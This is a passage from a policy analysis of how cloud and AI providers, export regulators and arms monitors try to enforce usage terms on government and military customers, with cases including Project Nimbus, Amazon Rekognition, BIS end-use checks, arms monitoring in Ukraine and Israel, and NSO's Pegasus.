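Google's public statement may therefore be literally accurate but give the wrong impression. The company saw the policy as a tool against illegal content such as sexual imagery and computer viruses. It rated the risk that Israel would violate the policy as "relatively low", because a government shouldn't be posting such material.

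Google said that "nothing has changed" when asked about the leaked terms, and declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it doesn't have "visibility into" what its customers run on its cloud. Israel's finance ministry confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" but refused to release them. In 2021, a lawyer for the ministry told reporters who asked whether the companies could ever end the service that "according to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

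Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted these conditions. The customer could then use their services to avoid Microsoft's terms.

### Photographs on Amazon's cloud

Amazon's part in the surveillance of Palestinians became public a year before the Guardian's article about Microsoft, but it has received less attention than Microsoft's. In August 2024, +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had stored some intelligence from its mass surveillance of Gaza on Amazon's servers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces their investigation.

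In November 2026, the Guardian published documents on a larger project. The Israeli military had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail'in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon'un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026), a Greek account of the same investigation, adds that the recognition technology was Amazon's and that the military had told the company what it was doing.

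If Sigmalive's account is right, customer privacy doesn't explain why Amazon failed to notice, because Amazon could have found out without reading any files. Amazon would also be more closely involved than a company that only stored the pictures. Under the leaked Nimbus terms, however, Amazon could know all this and still have no right to suspend the service. *How Silicon Valley became central to Israel's war on Palestinians* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that activists have cited the photographs as further evidence against the large technology companies.

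### Amazon's pause on police facial recognition

Amazon once restricted government customers in the United States. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it stopped police departments from using the face-comparison feature of its Rekognition software for a year. It later extended the pause indefinitely.

A rule like Amazon's pause on police use of Rekognition for face comparison is fairly easy to apply, because the company only has to know who the customer is and which feature it wants. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance was harder to apply because it depended on what was in the files. Amazon's pause was also narrow. In early 2024, a Justice Department list of AI projects showed the FBI preparing to use Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images and video. Amazon denied relaxing the pause, which it said covered face comparison by police in criminal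 investigations. The FBI's project, as described, was consistent with Amazon's denial. Police could also buy face comparison from other companies.

### Who found the problem, and how quickly

| Case | Who brought it to light | Time before the company acted | What the company cut | Customer's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Journalists, with sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence | 50 days from the article, about three years from the first storage | Some storage and AI services for one unit | Amazon, according to reported plans |
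| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus | Journalists, from leaked documents | Not applicable, because the contract reportedly forbids a cutoff | Not applicable | None needed |
| Amazon and US police | Public criticism, not a reported breach | Not applicable | One feature for one type of customer | Other vendors |

In the Israeli cases, journalists published the first reports, and they relied on people inside the companies or the government who would talk or leak documents, not on the companies' own monitoring. Microsoft acted 50 days after the article, which is quick for a large company investigating a military customer. The bigger problem is that the unit had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, years before the article.

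Some employees helped by supplying information that showed Microsoft's investigators where to look. Others helped by protesting, which made that information harder for the company to ignore. The New Arab counted a dozen Microsoft employees whom the company had fired or the police had arrested. Microsoft had an ordinary reason to discipline some of them, because protesters had broken into Smith's office. But an employee who has noticed something odd in a military account may not distinguish punishment for trespassing from punishment for speaking up.

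Google faces a similar risk. Staff who resigned from its DeepMind laboratory in 2026 over military sales said that oversight of how customers use its systems was inadequate and that colleagues kept quiet for fear of damaging their careers, according to וולמן (2026), in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*, a Hebrew-language report. Microsoft's anonymous reporting channel is a sensible response to that fear.

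### Breaches that never surface

As with Meta's Llama license, the known cases can't show how often military customers break their suppliers' terms, because nothing in the public record indicates what share of breaches becomes public. If half of them do, there is one hidden breach for each known one, but if only one in 20 does, there are 19.

The public was unusually likely to learn about the calls stored on Azure. The war in Gaza had divided Microsoft's workforce, reporters already had sources in Israeli intelligence, and the project was so large that many engineers had worked on it. If a small unit misused a language model on a classified American network, far fewer people would know, and any of them who gave documents to a newspaper could go to prison.

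Successful enforcement can stay hidden too. Microsoft gave Israel emergency help in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, but refused some of its requests. The public learned of those refusals only because Microsoft mentioned them in its May 2025 statement defending itself against criticism. Other providers may have turned down or cut off a military customer and had no reason to announce it.

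## What end-use checks on exports have achieved

Governments have sold sensitive goods on conditions for decades, and they send people abroad to check whether buyers comply. Auditors have published reviews of how well this works, so the failures are much easier to study than those of the cloud companies. The main tool is the end-use check, an inspection or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as promised.

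### From license to inspection

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses American exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter's application names the item, the buyer, the final user and the purpose. The bureau can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as requiring the item to stay at one site. The buyer may also have to sign an end-user statement, in which it says who will use the item and for what, and promises not to pass it on without permission. The signature is little proof that the buyer will comply, but it makes a buyer who lies easier to prosecute. Breaking a license condition is also illegal, whereas breaking a developer's usage policy is at most a breach of contract.

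The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers trade related to Russia and Belarus, describes how an end-use check works. A specialist uses shipping records, license files and intelligence reports to pick a risky shipment, then notifies the foreign government or the company. An officer, usually one posted to a US embassy, visits the buyer, looks for the item and collects evidence. The officer recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

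A "favorable" rating means the buyer is using the item as the rules allow. An "unfavorable" rating means the officer found signs of misuse or diversion, and the specialist must open an investigative lead. The rating is "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company refused entry or had no office at its stated address. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialist must put the company on an internal watch list so that officials examine its next license application more closely.

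Advance notice of a visit gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The visit also covers only one day, so an officer can find a machine tool in the right factory without learning what it made last month.

### How many checks, and how many failures

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them took place before the goods shipped. The bureau processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so there were roughly six checks for every 100 applications. That ratio overstates the share of licensed shipments that were checked, because the bureau also checks shipments that needed no license, and one license can cover many shipments.

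The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment checks against 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one check per 14,600 exports. This ratio is too harsh a measure, since most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods that didn't need inspection. The most important number would be the share of sensitive licensed shipments that officers checked in person, which these figures don't give.

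The bureau had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Officers posted abroad did about 88% of that year's checks, or about 135 each if there were 12 all year. By July 2026 the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and its head, Kessler, asked Congress for enough money to raise that number to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

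The best recent figures on how many checks fail come from the inspector general's audit of Russia and Belarus, since the annual report doesn't give the share. The audit covers 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, of which about 80% were favorable, 6% unfavorable and 14% unverified. Specialists had chosen these shipments because they looked risky, so the failure rate for trade in general is probably lower. But some of the favorable ratings may be wrong, and the unverified group could contain the worst offenders.

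The State Department runs a separate program, Blue Lantern, for commercial arms exports. *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that more than a third of the cases Blue Lantern closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavorable. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that the share fell to just under a third the next year. The two programs select and classify their cases differently, so the gap between these shares and the other program's 6% doesn't show that arms buyers are less honest than electronics buyers.

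### What happened after a bad result

The bureau often failed to act on what its officers found. Of the 38 unfavorable checks related to Russia and Belarus, seven had no investigative lead. Among the companies in the 94 unverified ones, 15 never reached the watch list, and 19 were added only after auditors from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General asked about them. One addition took 706 days. The auditors also found that shipping records and other evidence were missing from the bureau's central system for 111 of the 157 checks they examined.

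The China audit found similar problems. Ninety-nine of the 642 checks were still open in the bureau's files, including 23, on goods worth $1.75 million, that officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, nobody had added the Chinese company to the watch list. Managers learned of all this from the auditors, because their software couldn't alert them to an overdue check, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General.

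A 2020 audit had already found that specialists used inconsistent methods and left some checks open for years. The bureau agreed then to write better procedures, but the inspector general found that the new ones mostly explained how to enter data.

These audits show that an office can have the right to inspect, use it, record a violation and still impose no consequence. The checks may still improve compliance, since a company that expects a visit may behave better, but the inspector general found that the bureau has no real ability to measure how much they do.

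Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. A few large cases explain much of the increase. Cadence Design Systems, which sold chip-design software and hardware to restricted Chinese buyers, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. In February 2026, Applied Materials settled for $252 million over chipmaking equipment. The bureau didn't mention an end-use check in describing either case, so the fines are better evidence that it can punish exporters than that its visits catch buyers who break the rules.

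### Smuggled AI chips

Federal prosecutors have brought large smuggling cases over AI chips, even though the chips ought to be easy to control because they are physical, expensive and numbered, and a few companies make nearly all of them. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The Justice Department announced a smaller case in December 2025, in which a Texas network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some under false labels.

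The $2.5 billion alleged by prosecutors would buy roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips, if a server holds eight chips and costs between $300,000 and $500,000. This estimate covers a single scheme and assumes that the allegation is true and the prices are right. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Congress that smugglers had moved "billions of dollars' worth" of chips to China, but it also relied on Justice Department cases, which leave out undetected shipments.

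In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate the total number of chips smuggled in 2024 from indirect evidence. Their median estimate was 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about undetected smuggling, even of physical goods.

### Licenses for remote use

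A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet doesn't need to smuggle one. Regulators have therefore begun to control who uses chips as well as where they are located.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The conditions require the exporter to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, and the Chinese buyer to vet its own customers, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

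Under guidance from May 2026, a company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a license for advanced chips even if its data center is outside China. Operators already running such chips may continue for now if they are "bona fide", a term the guidance does not define, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. An officer who visits one of these data centers cannot check compliance by counting chips, because the evidence is in the operator's customer accounts. Those accounts may not show the real customer, since a shell company can rent computing power as easily as it can buy a server.

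This rule poses a problem much closer to an AI developer's than the older controls do, because its condition concerns what happens inside a machine that hasn't moved. The operator's task is still easier than the developer's because, as with Amazon's pause on police face comparison, the operator has to know only who the customer is and what it is buying. The rule is also too new to have an enforcement record.

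### Arms sold to governments

Governments that buy American weapons must use them only for agreed purposes, get permission before transferring them, and keep them secure. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a substantial violation can end a country's eligibility for further sales. Pentagon staff at US embassies monitor compliance. For the most sensitive items, such as Stinger missiles and night vision devices, they must inspect the storage sites and count the items by serial number every year.

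These checks suit rules on security and transfer, but they are much weaker at enforcing limits on what the weapons are used for, which is the kind of condition a developer's red line imposes. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to identify misuse, and two years later defense officials were still working with the State Department on a study of the program. An inspector can establish that 40 missiles are missing from a bunker because the army fired them, but not whether it fired them at a lawful target.

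GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's list of suspected end-use violations had 158 entries in February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and it couldn't show that it had decided whether the law required it to report most of the others. In one case that had been open for five years, an official didn't remember a report that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization.

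News reports or social media, rather than inspections, revealed 12 of the incidents, and the buyers themselves reported 15. A defense official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly stored night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. Such reluctance is understandable, since the same staff manage both those relations and the arms sales.

Enforcement also depended on how the agreements were worded. The Pentagon reported that one country might be using an aircraft for unauthorized purposes. The State Department concluded that this was not a violation because the agreement hadn't clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and then told the embassy to clarify the terms. An AI developer could likewise struggle to show that a customer had violated a contract with vague terms such as "unconstrained monitoring" or "appropriate human oversight."

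The threat to stop sales is also less firm than the statute suggests. GAO chose 12 incidents in 12 countries for closer study and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new sales to those countries during the investigations. State had no record of findings or actions for 10 of the 12 incidents. The investigations might have cleared some of the buyers, and an accusation alone shouldn't stop an ally's supplies. State has used the penalty at least once, pausing aid to a country after confirming an unauthorized transfer.

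The State Department had a separate procedure for handling reports that a foreign force had harmed civilians with American weapons. It told GAO in December 2025 that it no longer used the procedure, partly because it lacked resources, though it still tracks some incidents when it reviews arms transfers.

### Ukraine and Israel

Ukraine is the clearest success in this record. In June 2023, the Pentagon was late in accounting for 60% of the sensitive items it was supposed to track there, worth about $1 billion. By May 2024, the share had fallen to 12%, worth about $200 million, even though the total value of tracked items had grown from $1.69 billion to $2.61 billion. These figures come from the Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024).

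The inspector general credits better inventory procedures and the Pentagon's decision to let Ukrainian soldiers scan bar codes and report the results when American staff couldn't safely travel. The Intercept (2025) also cites extra staff. American officials could check the Ukrainian lists against their own records of what they had shipped, and they found discrepancies. The method worked less well where the American records were poor. No inventory data existed for 30% of the items that other countries had passed on to Ukraine.

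The improvement was in counting the exported equipment. An earlier audit of Ukraine aid, from January 2024, found no misuse or diversion, but the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, said that looking for it would "fall beyond the scope of this project", according to Federal Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024).

In Israel, by contrast, monitoring became less complete. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) assessed the same kind of monitoring after the attack of October 7, 2023. By November 2024, the Pentagon had up-to-date checks on only 44% of the items available for inspection, down from 69% before the war, according to the Dayton Daily News. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that officials also failed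 to track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, many of which Israel had already sent to its forces.

The office in Israel blamed the war and a shortage of staff, but Ukraine was also at war, so war alone can't explain the difference. The two agencies that oversee the office hadn't inspected it, whereas auditors had returned to Ukraine repeatedly to see whether the Pentagon had fixed earlier faults. Both countries had serial numbers and the same legal duty to check, so the repeated audits are a plausible explanation, though two countries are too few to prove it.

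### NSO Group and Pegasus

NSO Group, a private Israeli company that sells to security services, is an even closer comparison. Its spyware, Pegasus, can take over a phone without the owner touching anything. NSO sells only to governments, and its contracts allow them to use Pegasus only to fight serious crime and terrorism.

NSO said in 2021 that it didn't operate its Pegasus spyware for customers and couldn't see their targets' data, but that customers had to provide this data if NSO investigated them. By that account, NSO had a right to inspect how a customer had used Pegasus, which no published AI contract gives a developer over its models. Court papers unsealed in November 2024 suggested that NSO was more involved than it had said. According to WhatsApp, customers only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps.

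In the same papers, NSO acknowledged that it had disconnected ten customers for abuse. In the best-documented instance of misuse, Britain's High Court found in 2021 that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, had used Pegasus against his former wife, Princess Haya, during a custody case in London. NSO ended the contract. A supplier can cut off a government, but NSO acted after the harm, and other customers had used Pegasus against journalists and activists for years.

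Outsiders exposed much of this. In 2019, WhatsApp discovered that attackers were using its network to reach about 1,400 users. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, helped it identify more than 100 of those users as journalists, human rights workers and other members of civil society. WhatsApp sued NSO, which argued that it shared the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for. A federal appeals court rejected that argument, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains.

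WhatsApp won its case against NSO Group on liability in late 2024, and a jury awarded damages in 2025, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, later cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million (CyberScoop, *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*) but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again. The order was the heavier penalty, since NSO had told the court that the order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal, in which eleven rights groups have joined Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting WhatsApp.

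Enforcing the order has been harder. In June 2026, WhatsApp accused NSO of new attacks and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. She refused in October because the evidence wasn't clear and convincing. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that WhatsApp had relied on one of its security engineers and, in Hamilton's words, "took a calculated risk in choosing to limit the level of detail". A company that reveals how it detects an attack helps the attacker avoid detection next time. An AI developer with evidence from a classified network would have less choice about how much to reveal, because the government could decide what the developer was allowed to show a judge.

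The lawsuit also put the whole penalty on the supplier. None of the governments that chose the targets had to pay anything.

### Testing AI models against this record

The end-use checks that achieved something tended to share four conditions: the goods could be counted, inspectors had a right to see them, the buyer expected to be penalized for breaking the terms, and whoever did the checking answered to neither the buyer nor the seller.

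| Case | Countable | Right to inspect | Penalty | Independent checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department checks | Yes | Yes, but a buyer may refuse entry | Fines and lost licenses, with poor follow-up | Inspector general | Some diversion found, overall effect unmeasured |
| US arms in Ukraine | Yes | Yes, partly by self-reporting | Loss of future arms, in law | Inspector general, repeatedly | Overdue checks fell from 60% to 12% |
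| US arms in Israel | Yes | Yes | Loss of future arms, in law | Inspector general | Up-to-date checks fell from 69% to 44% |
| Pegasus | No | Yes, in an investigation | Disconnection | Researchers and WhatsApp | Ten customers cut off, after abuse |
| AI model on a classified network | No | None published | Loss of future models | Possible, but none named in a published contract | No public record |

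Arms inspectors can use a serial number to account for a Javelin missile, which can be in only one place. An AI model is a file, so an agency can copy it to a second server without anything going missing from the first. Hardware attestation could work somewhat like a serial number by showing that the approved model is running. The developer could then account for the model but, like the arms inspectors, could not tell what it was used for.

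A right to inspect is easier to supply, since the parties could write it into a contract. The experience in Ukraine suggests that an agency could even do much of the reporting itself, if someone held a separate record to check its reports against. For missiles, that record was the shipping list. For an AI model, it might be the cloud host's usage meter, which would show whether the agency had left a large amount of use out of its log, but not whether it had described the logged use truthfully.

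A developer is weakest at penalizing violations, because the Pentagon can replace it, as it replaced Anthropic. Ukraine, by contrast, could not get many of its weapons elsewhere. Even the State Department, which can block a sale by law, has been slow to investigate buyers it wants to keep. A company that depends on a customer's revenue has the same motive to overlook violations, and no statute requires it to report what it finds.

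The record of independent checking is more encouraging. Inspectors general and GAO publicly exposed most of the failures described here while examining their own government. Their independence has limits, since Trump dismissed Storch and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, but their offices have since published critical audits, including the one on Israel and both on the Commerce Department. A bigger problem is that the arms audits, like the reviews of military AI so far, mostly examined procedures and staffing, not what the customer did.

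### A company checking its own government

In export control, a state checks a buyer, whereas a developer that sells to the Pentagon would be checking its own government. Better technology wouldn't change this. A state enforcing export controls makes the rules, can fine or prosecute people who break them, and has embassies and intelligence agencies to help it check. When the government is the customer, it decides what is secret, interprets the law that the contract refers to, and can punish the supplier, as it punished Anthropic. A Chinese factory that objects to an American inspection has no similar power to blacklist the Commerce Department.

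NSO could disconnect Dubai because Dubai had no authority over it. It would have been harder to disconnect an agency of the Israeli government, which licenses NSO's exports.

A developer is better placed to get its usage limits enforced when it sells to a foreign army than when it sells to the Pentagon. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can put export controls on AI models, so it could in principle make the developer's limits a condition of the export license and send officials to check that the army follows them. But it would have little reason to do so for limits that it refuses to accept as a customer.
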